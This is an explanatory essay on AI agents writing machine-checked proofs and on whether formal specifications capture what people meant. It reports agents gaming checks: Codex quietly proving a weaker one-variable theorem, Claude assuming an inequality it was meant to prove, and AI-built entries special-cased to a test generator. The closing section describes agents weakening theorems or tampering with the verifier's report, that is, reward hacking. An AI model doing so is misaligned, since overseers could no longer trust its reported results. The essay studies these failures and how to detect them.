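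The number of attempts a search needs also depends on how soon a wrong choice shows up. The figure of 100,000 assumes that wrong choices show up only at the end of a path. If each choice could be checked as soon as it was made, the search would need at most 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 50 attempts. Terms and many tactics are close to this case, because the proof assistant rejects a bad one immediately. A person who settles one of them for the agent saves it at most ten attempts.

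Invariants are closer to the unfavourable case. When an agent adopts the hopeless invariant b ≥ 10 for the guard, each failed subgoal looks like a failure of tactics, so the agent may try many tactics before it reconsiders the invariant. Ganguly and colleagues describe the same difficulty with Lean. It gives feedback on each step, but the effects of a poor decomposition or a missing lemma may only show many steps later. A person who suggests b ≥ 0 spares the agent all the work it would do under the wrong invariant.

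A good lemma also shrinks the search for a proof. A proof with ten successive choices and ten options at each has ten billion possible paths. If a person states a lemma that divides the proof into two independent halves of five choices, each half has at most 100,000 paths. The halves can be searched separately, so their path counts add instead of multiplying, and the total is at most 200,000. Choosing the right tactic at one step would only reduce ten billion paths to one billion.

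### How far automation gets once people have chosen the statement

Benchmarks for proving agents supply the formal statement, so they measure how well automation makes the lower-level choices. Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications in three languages. They tested nine models on those that passed quality checks, and counted a task as solved if any model solved it. On that measure, the models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny (a programming language with a built-in verifier), 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single model solved 18% of the Lean tasks.

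Yao returned to 423 of the Lean tasks in 2026. In a setup like the original one, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of them without reasoning before it answered. Yao then let it reason, see its earlier attempts and search Lean's library, and it solved 60.3% with ten calls and 95.0% with fifty. It had no hints about the proofs.

Several other benchmarks are also nearly solved. EasyProver proved or refuted all 189 tasks in Verina, one of the three sets that Yao used, and 597 of 600 conditions from an industrial collection. *AxDafny* (2026) describes an agent that used Gemini 3.1 Pro to verify 725 of 782 programs in DafnyBench (92.7%), up from a best result of 68% in June 2024.

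Ganguly and colleagues therefore built a harder test. They had AI write Rust solutions to programming puzzles, translated the programs into Lean with Aeneas, and had a separate agent write properties for them. The proofs must handle details such as integer overflow and loops that update a list in place. EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 statements (52.7%), with a 30-minute limit for each. Some of the unproved statements may be false, since the method deliberately generates both true and false properties.

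These tests mostly involve small programs. Yang and colleagues took 849 tasks from eight verified Rust systems, including an operating system, a memory allocator and a storage system. The average task came with 947 lines of code and specifications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 in an ordinary coding agent did best, proving 81% of the tasks.

The task design makes that figure less impressive than it looks. Each task omitted the proof of one function but included the statements of the lemmas that the original proof used. The agent therefore started with the human experts' division of the problem and mainly had to find the steps within each part.

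The agent did much worse when it had to find an invariant itself. It proved only 37% of the tasks from a controller for Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many computers. For the tasks it failed, the human proofs often relied on an invariant stronger than the property being proved. The branching calculation would lead us to expect this, but the controller tasks were also by far the largest, and large tasks were harder in general.

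Yang and colleagues also tested whether general advice about proof strategy helps a model. They wrote a system with detailed instructions on when to use induction, case analysis and other techniques. With it, the small model o4-mini proved 41% of the tasks, compared with 17% in an ordinary coding agent. But Sonnet 4.5 did better without the instructions. It did benefit from help with the particular problem. Experts had left long but incomplete proofs for 17 functions, and Sonnet 4.5 finished 16 when it could see the partial proofs and only 6 when it started from nothing.

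### What people still decided in four projects

Project reports cover choices that are fixed in advance in a benchmark. The Galois account, from 2025, is the oldest of the four. Its author used Claude Code in 2025 to formalise a 2009 paper on concurrent programs, which the author had co-written. Claude wrote the plan, and the author acted as a "project manager", telling it which stage to start and correcting it when it went wrong. The author wrote almost no Lean. Halfway through the plan, the project had 2,535 lines.

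Claude usually went in the right direction but needed at least one more round of feedback. It often got stuck on an error and kept trying similar repairs, especially after a change to one of the central data types. The worst mistakes were rare misunderstandings that caused no error message. Claude wrote them into its comments and later treated those comments as true. The author needed experience with proof assistants to fix these mistakes, and thought the project had probably taken longer than it would have by hand.

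Agents have improved a great deal, mostly at the lower levels of a proof. Bayazıt and colleagues cite a test of GPT-3.5 on 579 theorems about distributed systems, in which the model often correctly chose induction but couldn't find the tactics to prove the resulting subgoals. By contrast, in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (Tekriwal, Teranishi and colleagues, 2026), agents proved most subgoals and made most of their mistakes in the statements and definitions.

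Tekriwal and colleagues gave agents complete pen-and-paper proofs about numerical methods and asked them to translate these into Lean. For a standard method of solving linear equations, Claude proved 8 of 11 lemmas and theorems in about three hours. It stated the other three correctly but couldn't prove them because Lean's library lacked the necessary theory. Aristotle, an agent specialised in mathematics, supplied the theory and proved all three in six hours.

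Claude had more trouble with a theorem about rounding errors in a long sum. Its first version assumed that the numbers had an unlimited range, though computers usually store them with a limited one. It also assumed an inequality it was supposed to prove and never defined the summing procedure in the theorem. The researchers found these problems by reading the Lean code. Claude produced a satisfactory version on the sixth attempt, after they gave it the procedure and explained the intended strategy several times. By contrast, OpenAI's Codex agent proved a rule for rewriting programs in 4 minutes and 18 seconds without help when a paper proof had already fixed every definition and convention.

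Tekriwal and colleagues conclude that agents are effective at local proof work once experts have fixed the overall design, but unreliable at creating that design. They used different agents on different problems, so the choice of agent may explain some of this gap. Codex also made a mistake similar to Claude's. When it couldn't prove a theorem about functions of several variables, it proved only the one-variable version until the researchers reminded it that this was not allowed.

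*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a larger project with less supervision. Agents wrote security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for verification, including encryption routines and programs that exchange encrypted messages. The verifier proved 49,280 conditions. The human supervisor wrote no code or proof steps but gave strategic hints, chose between the agents' proposals and reviewed the specifications. The supervisor also decided when the automatic solvers had reached their limit. In those cases the agents wrote the proofs in Isabelle instead.

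Philipp estimates that this took 20 to 40 times less human labour than verification by hand. The estimate comes from one encryption scheme, which took a junior developer about six weeks (240 working hours) by hand and took about six hours of supervising the agents. That ratio is 40, and Philipp halves it to allow for reviewing and for preparing the agents' instructions. This single comparison concerns a fairly weak property, that the program never fails with errors such as overflow or reading outside an array. Most of the collection has no proof that it computes the right result.

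The verifier also missed mistakes in what the agents had chosen to prove. In a program for secure remote login, an agent swapped two of the values that go into the encryption keys. No specification covered their order, so every proof succeeded. The mistake was found when the program failed to exchange its first encrypted message with a standard implementation.

Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, went further and read no proofs. In five weeks of evenings and weekends, Hickey directed five long-running Claude agents that wrote more than 320,000 lines of Lean mathematics, a verified compiler and the design of a small processor. Agents checked each other's work, and each had to stop and report failure when it used up its budget for a task. Hickey met with them about once a day, with 20 meetings and one design veto on record. The project's log lists more than 250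 mistakes, including out-of-date citations and claims that were too broad. The kernel guaranteed that no incorrect proof entered the record.

Hickey read no proofs, but supervising the agents still took much of his time. During the last five days, when he measured the time carefully, he worked with them for 37 hours and 21 minutes, or about seven and a half hours a day. That total includes short breaks, so it overstates the time he was paying attention. His involvement grew over the five weeks and shifted from running the machinery to deciding on statements and designs. The agents could work alone for long periods, once for almost 21 hours, because he had settled the designs beforehand and other agents had tried to find faults in them.

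### Whether people should stop guiding steps altogether

Hickey's method suggests a more radical policy, in which people never advise an agent on how to prove anything. The case for it has four premises:

1. A correct kernel accepts only valid proofs, whoever chose the steps.
2. Advice about steps can therefore only save time and money.
3. Automated search now costs less than an expert's attention.
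4. Experts are needed elsewhere, because a kernel can't check whether the statement and the model are right.

If all four are true, experts should spend their time on statements and models and leave the rest to the agents. Hickey delegates a little less, because he still rules on designs, which usually include the main lemmas.

The opening premise holds if the whole trusted base is correct and the proof contains no unreliable steps. The cost premise holds for most steps. Yao's ten-call runs with GPT-5.4 cost about 15 cents per task, much less than a minute of an expert's time. In the operating system that Yang and colleagues studied, Sonnet 4.5 completed 23 of 25 unfinished functions, taking an average of 13.5 minutes and $8.45. But a few choices can make a search thousands of times longer, which the average doesn't show. When an agent has spent a day on a hopeless invariant, it is cheaper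 to ask an expert who can suggest a better one in a sentence than to let the agent continue.

Overall cost figures are also unreliable. Hickey calculated how much verification added to the cost of the work, then withdrew the result the same day because another run changed it by a factor of 52.

A policy that fits these tradeoffs would let agents choose their own tactics and terms, and ask a person about invariants and lemmas only when progress stops. Averill similarly argues that AI should for now take over the mechanical and repetitive parts of proving instead of replacing human mathematical reasoning. The newest benchmark results suggest that agents can already do more than that on small programs.

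Advice saves time and money, but people also learn by working on a proof. Agents' proofs are often hard to learn from. On the tasks that Sonnet 4.5 solved, its proofs had a median length of 24 lines, compared with 9 for the human versions. In one proof of 17 lines, 16 were unnecessary. A program can delete such lines, but a short proof can still be hard to learn from. A person who never works on a proof may also miss a flaw in the theorem.

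Agents can find some of these flaws themselves. According to one lemma in the operating system, if you remove the first item from a list, the rest of the list doesn't contain that item. After several failed proofs, Sonnet 4.5 found the counterexample [1, 1] and suggested adding a condition that the list has no repeated items. It also proposed changes to four other lemmas, and the experts agreed with all five. People don't need to choose proof steps to benefit from this, but somebody has to read the agent's report and decide whether to change the lemma. With the swapped encryption values, the proofs succeeded, so nobody had a reason to look again.

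When a program changes, its proof often needs repair. Bayazıt and colleagues mention a project to verify a Haskell library, which needed 8.9 lines of proof for every line of code. Most of that project's code still runs only on a 2019 version of Rocq because it is incompatible with later ones. Maintenance is a weaker objection to formal proof when agents are cheap, because a company can have them write a new proof instead of paying someone to understand the old one.

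How much has to be rewritten still depends on the abstractions. Suppose the company changes how the guard decides whether to pay. If a hundred proofs rely only on a lemma that every request preserves b ≥ 0, the agent has to reprove only that lemma, but if they refer directly to the guard's code, all of them may break. Agents don't reliably choose the better arrangement. Yang and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 failed many tasks from another operating system because it kept trying to inspect definitions that the developers had deliberately hidden, although the available lemmas were enough. A person who chooses these abstractions guides the proof and saves work every time the program changes.

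### Whether the results depend on experts

The people in these projects were unusually well qualified. Hickey, a former Caltech professor who had built a proof assistant, does not claim that other researchers would get the same results. According to the Galois account, expertise was indispensable for dealing with the worst mistakes. If agents succeed only when an expert has designed the project, companies without one can't hand over the lower-level choices and expect a useful theorem.

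Two small controlled studies give some idea of how less experienced people do with AI help. Carreira, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?*, tested 14 master's students on a formal methods course. Each student worked on two Dafny problems for up to 30 minutes, one with ChatGPT and one without. The average grade was 17.39 out of 20 with ChatGPT and 9.36 without it. All 14 passed with ChatGPT, but only five passed without it.

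ChatGPT helped less when the students had to decide what to prove. It raised the average from 9.90 to 19.52 on the parts that supplied a specification, and from 8.82 to 15.26 on the parts where students also had to write the specification. These were different exercises, so some of the gap may reflect their difficulty.

In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026) asked seven people who knew at least basic Lean to translate mathematical theorems and their proofs into it. Each person worked on six problems, three with any AI tools they liked and three without AI. An answer counted as correct only if both the statement and the proof were right. Access to AI raised the probability of a correct answer by 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10 to 50). It had no clear effect on the time taken, but the study was too small to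 rule out a difference of more than 40 minutes per problem in either direction.

Most participants did the bulk of the work themselves and used AI to find lemmas or complete short passages. One person with little experience let AI do nearly everything and got only one problem right. Collins and colleagues also ran a survey in late 2025, in which two thirds of the 27 people who gave usable answers wanted to use AI but keep control of the strategy or the creative work. Both the study and the survey came before the recent rise of coding agents, so their results may already be out of date.

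Both studies measured how much AI helps people, but a supervisor deciding whether to advise an agent needs to know how much people help the AI. The closest evidence is the comparison on the 17 unfinished functions, with 16 successes against 6. However, that comparison used a model that is now more than a year old, and the experts had already written most of each proof, which is far more help than suggesting an invariant.

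## Whether the formal statement says what people meant

A formal statement is adequate if it expresses what people meant to require. A kernel can't check this because it has no record of what they meant.

### Faulty versions of the guard's theorem

Suppose an agent rewrites the purchasing guard for natural numbers, which seems reasonable for amounts of money, and deletes the test that compares the request with the balance:

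```
def pay (b x : Nat) : Nat := b - x

theorem never_negative (b : Nat) (xs : List Nat) :
    0 ≤ xs.foldl pay b := Nat.zero_le _
```

Lean accepts this. `Nat` is its type for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and `Nat.zero_le` is a library proof that every such number is at least 0. The proof would work for any definition of `pay`, so the theorem is vacuous, meaning that it is provable but rules out nothing. Subtraction on `Nat` stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. If the agent requests 5 when the balance is 3, the guard pays, the real account goes 2 into debt, and the guard records a balance of 0.

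Integers remove that fault, but the original theorem about integers is too weak. Suppose the balance is 100 and the agent requests −50. The test −50 ≤ 100 succeeds, and the new balance is 100 − (−50) = 150. If the payment system ignores negative payments, the agent can now spend 150 from a budget of 100. The recorded balance never drops below zero, so the theorem still holds. The company could rule this out by also requiring the guard to refuse negative requests.

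Contradictory assumptions can make a theorem vacuous too. Suppose someone wants to assume that no request in the list exceeds the starting balance, but writes

```
(h : ∀ x : Int, x ≤ b)
```

This line covers every integer, including b + 1, and b + 1 ≤ b is false for every b. Any statement can be proved from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept the theorem even for a guard that pays every request.

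Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe an AI translator that made a similar mistake. Researchers gave it the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The translator declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. The assumption is therefore impossible, which makes the false answer provable.

A statement may also look right but use a wrong definition. Suppose the theorem is that total payments never exceed the budget, but a helper function elsewhere in the file skips the first payment when adding them up. A guard that fails to deduct the first payment would satisfy the theorem. With a budget of 100, it could allow two payments of 100, and the helper would return a total of 100. The faulty multiplication in libcrux was this kind of mistake.

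One can describe all these faults with sets of runs. Let A be the set of runs that the statement allows and M the set that the company meant to allow. A correct proof shows that every run of the system is in A, so the company gets what it wanted if

A ⊆ M.

The theorem about integers fails this test because A contains the run in which the balance rises from 100 to 150. In the vacuous versions, A contains every run.

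People usually notice when a formal statement is too strict. If it forbids something the system is supposed to do, the proof fails and somebody investigates. Xena's guide gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that claims aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c and every n ≥ 3. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the definition, but no proof of it will pass the kernel's check.

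### How much there is to read

The Fermat statement is two lines long and uses only standard definitions, so a Lean expert would quickly notice the zero. Other statements are much longer, counting everything they depend on. According to Xena's guide, a recent Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet have.

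In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter. The guide's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list.

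The guide's best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a group on the list were defined wrongly, the real group would probably be missing, and the theorem would be false. But this reasoning works only for mistakes that make the statement false. A definition loose enough to let extra groups onto the list would make the theorem easier to prove.

Readers also have to check that they are looking at the right theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, many of them with Lean code. According to the guide, 290 results have code, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw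 only that the paper came with checked Lean code could easily assume it did.

### How well people read specifications

The division of labour between people and machines assumes that people can tell what a formal statement permits. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this assumption in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, using signal temporal logic, a language for rules about time. It can express rules such as "at every step up to 30, stay away from the opponents" or "at some step up to 30, reach the flag".

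In one study, 62 adults saw maps from a capture-the-flag game, each with rules for a team of robots. Thirteen of the adults were familiar with formal methods. For each map, the participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. If not, they had to say whether the rules were impossible to obey or allowed a losing plan. These are the same faults as contradictory assumptions and a statement that is too weak.

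On average the participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. The participants leaned towards that answer, doing well on valid specifications but getting more than half wrong when the rules allowed a losing plan. Showing the rules as English text or as a decision tree instead of a formula made no significant difference. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong.

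*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up at the same laboratory with 55 people. Participants judged each specification valid or invalid and scored 65% on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Some had to draw example runs before they answered, either three winning runs to call a specification valid or one losing run to call it invalid. They took almost twice as long as the control group, but they scored 67% with feedback on the runs and 66% without, which was not significantly better than the control group's 62%. The bias towards approval was not significant in this study.

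Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions with AI-written conditions on the functions' results, and asked them whether each condition was correct. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct conditions and 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

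One of the paper's examples shows how easy these mistakes are to miss. A function should return true if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. When the function returns true, the AI-written condition requires a close pair i and j with i ≠ j, but this compares the numbers' values instead of their positions. The condition therefore rejects the correct answer for the list 1, 1, because the two values are equal. It also checks nothing when the function returns false, so a function that always returned false would pass.

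Suppose 10% of an agent's statements are wrong, and a reader approves 74% of the right ones and 51% of the wrong ones, as these programmers did. Out of 1,000 statements, the reader approves 666 right ones and 51 wrong ones. About 7% of the approved statements are still wrong, so the review has reduced the error rate by less than a third.

Kaufman and Murali tested whether it helps to have the AI explain each formal statement in plain language, and found no overall benefit. Poor explanations made people less accurate than good ones did, and more confident than no explanation did. This overconfidence also limits what readers' opinions can show. In *SpecSyn*'s (2026) user study, 17 graduate students rated AI-written specifications as accurate and easy to understand, but overconfident readers would also give favourable ratings.

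These experiments do not show that a trained supervisor with a week for the task would do as badly. Most participants in the robot studies were new to the logic and had one session to learn it. The programmers were judging Python, with conditions generated by models that are now several years old. But the experts in the 2023 study did only a little better than the novices, so training in formal methods is probably not enough by itself.

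Practice in breaking rules may help more. One participant in the follow-up imagined that the robot was suicidal and trying to get caught. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman recommends a similar habit in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). To test the claim that a line meets a circle in at most two points, he suggests trying to picture a line that meets it in three. He believes theorems that Lean has checked, but considers this an appeal to authority until he has tried to refute them himself. The equivalent test for the guard is to look for a sequence of requests that satisfies the theorem but still costs the company money.

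Software can supply some of the examples. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool that displays runs satisfying a formula, so that the person writing the formula can see where it differs from what they meant. The researchers, who were trained in logic, found the tool useful for their own formulas about dangerous traffic situations. Unlike the experiments above, this evidence comes from people who were writing the formulas and could revise them, and there was no comparison group.

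### Sample cases

A supervisor can prepare examples with known answers and check that the statement accepts the good ones and rejects the bad ones. *SpecRL* (2026) automates the second half. A language model proposes plausible wrong outputs for a program, and the specification's score is

rejected wrong outputs ÷ all wrong outputs tried.

Suppose a program should return the largest number in an array, but its specification only requires a result of at least 0. For the array [3, 7], the specification accepts the wrong answer, 3, as well as the right answer, 7, which lowers the specification's score.

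Good examples can expose contradictory assumptions. One starting balance and one list of requests that satisfy the guard's assumptions are enough to show that those assumptions are consistent. No example can satisfy the assumption that every integer is at most b. A prover can also search for the contradiction directly. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for AI-built verified software, had two agents try to prove that its specifications were false of the reference program, impossible to satisfy or in conflict with each other. The agents found two contradictory specifications for one function that decodes characters, and seven others that were false because they lacked a condition on the allowed inputs. A person reviewed every finding.

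Sample cases miss whatever nobody thought to include, so a set with only positive requests would never reveal the guard's problem with −50. An AI system may also produce something that fits only the examples. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) examined the top five entries in a competition for fast matrix programs, which invited entries built with AI agents. All five had passed every accuracy test. When the researchers generated 1,050 new tests with the competition's own generator, each entry failed at least three, and the winner failed 155. Four of the five contained special code for matrices that the generator produces. These entries were programs, not specifications, but an agent rewarded for passing fixed examples could write a specification in the same way.

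### Changing the code to see whether the proof breaks

Mutation testing makes small changes to a program and checks whether its proof still goes through. If the changed program is wrong and still satisfies the statement, the statement is too weak. For the guard over integers, three changes give different results:

| Change to the guard | Does the theorem still hold? | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
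| Pay whenever x ≤ b + 1 | No. A balance of 3 and a request for 4 leave −1 | The theorem protects the spending limit |
| Refuse every request | Yes | Nothing is wrong, because a safety property doesn't require payment |
| Pay when x ≤ b, but leave the balance at b | Yes | The theorem doesn't connect the balance with the money spent |

The last change exposes a serious gap, because a guard with a balance of 100 could pay out 100 repeatedly without its recorded balance ever going negative. Mutation also exposes the vacuous version over natural numbers, because its proof remains valid after every change to `pay`.

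Amaral and Mendes (2025), in *MutDafny*, built a tool that makes 40 kinds of change to Dafny programs, and ran it on 794 of them. They examined by hand some of the changes that survived, meaning the program still verified, and found five weak specifications, or one for every 241 lines of code. Somebody has to sort the surviving changes because many are harmless, like the guard that refuses every request. A broken proof isn't conclusive either, because the changed program may still satisfy the statement but need a different proof.

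Other tools check how completely a specification determines what the program does. *DafnyCert* (2026) produces a certificate that a specification allows only one behaviour, or that it allows more. The guard's theorem allows many: with a balance of 100 and a request for 40, both 60 and 100 would be acceptable new balances. Safety properties often leave such freedom intentionally, so the certificate should prompt a person to decide whether the freedom is harmless. *DafnyCert* also describes an earlier tool, ProofPulse, in which a specification counts as strong if the proof uses every line of the program. ProofPulse would reject the theorem over natural numbers, because its proof uses none of the guard's code. But the guard would pass with the theorem over integers, whose proof uses both the test and the subtraction, even though that theorem allows endless payments.

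All these tools start from the program, so they can't reveal a requirement that is missing from both the program and the statement. The original guard has no test for negative requests, so a mutation has no such test to delete.

### A simpler restatement that follows from the theorem

In the method that Hickey calls Salt, the agents also produce a restatement in simpler vocabulary. If S is the proved statement and S′ the restatement, the kernel checks a proof of

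S → S′.

S′ can therefore be weaker than S but never stronger, so a supervisor who reads only S′ won't believe more about the system than the agents proved. For the guard, S′ might be "if the budget is 100 and the agent requests 70 and then 50, the final balance is not negative". Hickey compares this to turning an ordinary software test into a theorem.

The restatement can expose a vacuous theorem. If S assumes that every integer is at most b, nobody can apply it to a budget of 100, so it does not help prove S′. But the kernel would still accept S → S′ if the agent proved S′ separately, because any statement implies a true one. The supervisor would then learn that S′ is true, which is useful if S′ is worth knowing, but would learn nothing more about S. If S′ uses the same definitions as S, any mistakes in them affect both.

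S′ does not show the supervisor what was left out of the requirements. Hickey therefore begins by describing the goal in ordinary prose, has agents look for gaps and inconsistencies in the description, and then answers their questions in a recorded interview. A question such as "can a request be negative?" could come up at this stage. The final requirements and the tests for success are fixed before anybody writes code. The evidence for the method is one expert's project, and nobody has measured whether other readers understand the restatements.

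### Independent formalisations

Two agents can formalise the same requirement separately and then try to prove that their statements are equivalent. If one uses natural numbers for the guard and the other uses integers, the proof will fail and the supervisor will learn that the choice matters.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) examines CLEVER, a benchmark in which an AI system reads an English description of a program, writes a Lean specification and has to prove it equivalent to a human-written one. In a first run on all 161 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 proved equivalence for 59. For 66 others it reported an error in the human specification, and for 22 it reported that the English had two defensible readings. After further runs, the researchers concluded that 80 of the human specifications were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted all 80 findings. An earlier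 method based on automated testing had flagged 18.

The comparison was very good at finding mistakes but poor at grading specifications, because it rejected good ones along with bad ones. The researchers also asked Claude to write out all the reasonable readings of the tasks that had not yet matched. It produced 290 specifications for 105 tasks, and only 15 of them matched the human version.

Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement. Two specifications that no program can satisfy are equivalent, as Sosso and colleagues point out, so two useless statements can pass a comparison. Agents with the same habits may also make the same mistake. For example, if both agents choose natural numbers for the guard, their statements will match and both will be vacuous.

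### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can compare the English requirement with the formal statement and look for differences. *SWE-Proof* (2026) describes a benchmark where agents repair real software and prove the repair correct. Programs check that a specification is consistent and that small changes break it. They can't check whether it matches the original bug report, whether it is strong enough to be worth proving, whether it gives away the answer, or whether a proof about a formal model of the code applies to the real code. AI reviewers look for faults on these four points. They rejected between a third and a half of the specifications that agents wrote as a separate task, and close to two thirds of those they wrote as part of a complete repair.

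*SWE-Proof* claims only that a specification that survives has withstood one attack by one reviewer with a limited budget. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of Verus specifications in which AI judges missed a quarter of the failures. If 40% of an agent's specifications were wrong, and a judge missed a quarter of those while approving all the good ones, about 14% of the approved specifications (10 of every 70) would be wrong.

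AI review sometimes fails much more badly. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes Meta's announcement of a Lean translation of 26 mathematics textbooks, with 45,000 checked declarations. AI systems had done most of the checking for faithfulness. Meta reported in its paper that the project had formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but a Lean user who went through that book reported that he couldn't find a single accurate formal statement of them. Human experts caught the problem quickly, but they already knew the textbook's contents, and people checking the requirements for a new program have no such familiar reference.

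### One specification for many tasks

People can skip most of this reading when the same definition of correctness applies to many programs. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* is a Lean translation of the 1,276 Rocq statements in a textbook on program verification. People built a generator that reads any Rocq source and produces the theorem that a correct translation must satisfy, so they did not write or review a specification for each statement. An agent writes the Lean version, a program converts it back to Rocq, and the agent proves that the result is equivalent to the original.

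Two propositions are normally called equivalent if each implies the other, but this test is too weak for checking translations because any two true propositions imply each other. "1 = 1" would be an acceptable translation of "this compiler is correct" if the compiler is correct. The generator therefore also requires the parts to correspond. If a theorem uses the guard's rule `pay`, its translation must have, in the matching position, a rule that gives the matching result for every balance and every request.

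AI agents translated 97% of the statements without help. People spent about 15 hours on six especially difficult ones, and the agents then finished the rest. Theorem Labs estimates that the whole job would have taken 2.75 years by hand.

The generator works because the original program already defines what the translation must do. Theorem Labs expects the same approach to suit optimisation and refactoring, where the new program should behave like the old one. The approach can't supply a requirement for something new, and it copies the original's faults, so a proved translation of the guard would still accept a request for −50. A mistake in the generator would also affect all 1,276 statements, which is a good reason to review it for far longer than anyone could review a single specification.

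### A correct theorem next to a different prose proof

A Lean proof often comes with a paper in ordinary prose. Lean may not have checked the paper's argument, though readers may assume it has. Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to turn a wrong proof of a true theorem into Lean. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the real value is 1. ChatGPT found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Lean confirmed the theorem, but the original proof is still wrong.

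Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound on a pressure term by a different argument. They don't say that the prose proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct.

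Mathematicians who want to learn from the paper, or to use its lemma with m + 4 derivatives, have to check the prose. A company relying on the guard usually needs only the theorem, so it loses nothing if the agent's English account of the proof is muddled, as long as the formal statement matches its requirement.

### Whether faithful translation is impossible

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can always translate mathematics faithfully. Their example is a textbook that lists polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on. For some e, it defines nₑ as the smallest natural number n for which the equation

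pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. It then sets r = 1/(nₑ + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if nₑ exists. A faithful translator has to find out whether it does, and must decline to translate the remark if it doesn't.

The argument connects this question to the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. No program can do this correctly in every case.

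1. Earlier work on equations gives a way to turn any program and input n into a polynomial equation that has a solution exactly when the program stops on n. Nine unknowns are enough.
2. For that polynomial, nₑ exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input.
3. Suppose a device could answer the halting problem. One could use it to test the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, but if the program stops on all of them, the testing would never end. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no other way of using the device always works either.

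Deciding whether nₑ exists is therefore harder than the halting problem. More complicated definitions of the same kind produce a sequence of ever harder questions with no upper limit.

Lean can accept a wrong translation, so running it until it accepts one doesn't solve the problem. For example, the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 always has the solution x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so no nₑ exists. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function gets nₑ = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the remark. A similar convention makes 3 − 5 equal 0 in the faulty guard.

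The theorem rules out a translator that, for every possible text, either translates it faithfully or correctly reports that it can't. It does not imply that any particular translation is wrong or impossible to check. For x₁ + x₂ − n, Bastounis and colleagues settle the question in one line. A translator may also say that it doesn't know, or add "if nₑ exists" to the statement as an explicit assumption. This technically changes the textbook's claim, but it lets a reader see what is in doubt. Program verification has a similar limit. No method can decide for every program whether it satisfies a given safety property, but people still prove such properties of particular programs.

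A single reviewed statement like the guard's usually poses a different difficulty. Simple arithmetic shows whether the theorem permits a request for −50, but the company has to say whether it objects to such a request, and someone has to think of asking.

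## Safeguards against proofs accepted for the wrong reason

Suppose the company has reviewed the theorem about its purchasing guard and tells an agent to report back when Lean accepts a proof. The agent can do this by proving the theorem, but it can also weaken the theorem, assume the part it can't prove, or tamper with the program that reports the result. The company sees the same approval message in every case. Researchers call these workarounds gaming the verifier, or reward hacking if they happen in training.

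### Approval as a reward and as a gate

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the attempts that scored well more likely in future. The simplest score for a proof is 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 otherwise. This score needs no human judge and, unlike a score from ordinary tests, covers every input. In deployment, the agent can't merge its code until the checker accepts the proof. If the checker rejects it, the agent tries again.

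Both uses favour whatever passes most easily. Let h be the probability that an attempt is a genuine proof, and f the probability that it is a fake that the checker accepts. In training, fakes earn this share of the rewards:

f ÷ (h + f).

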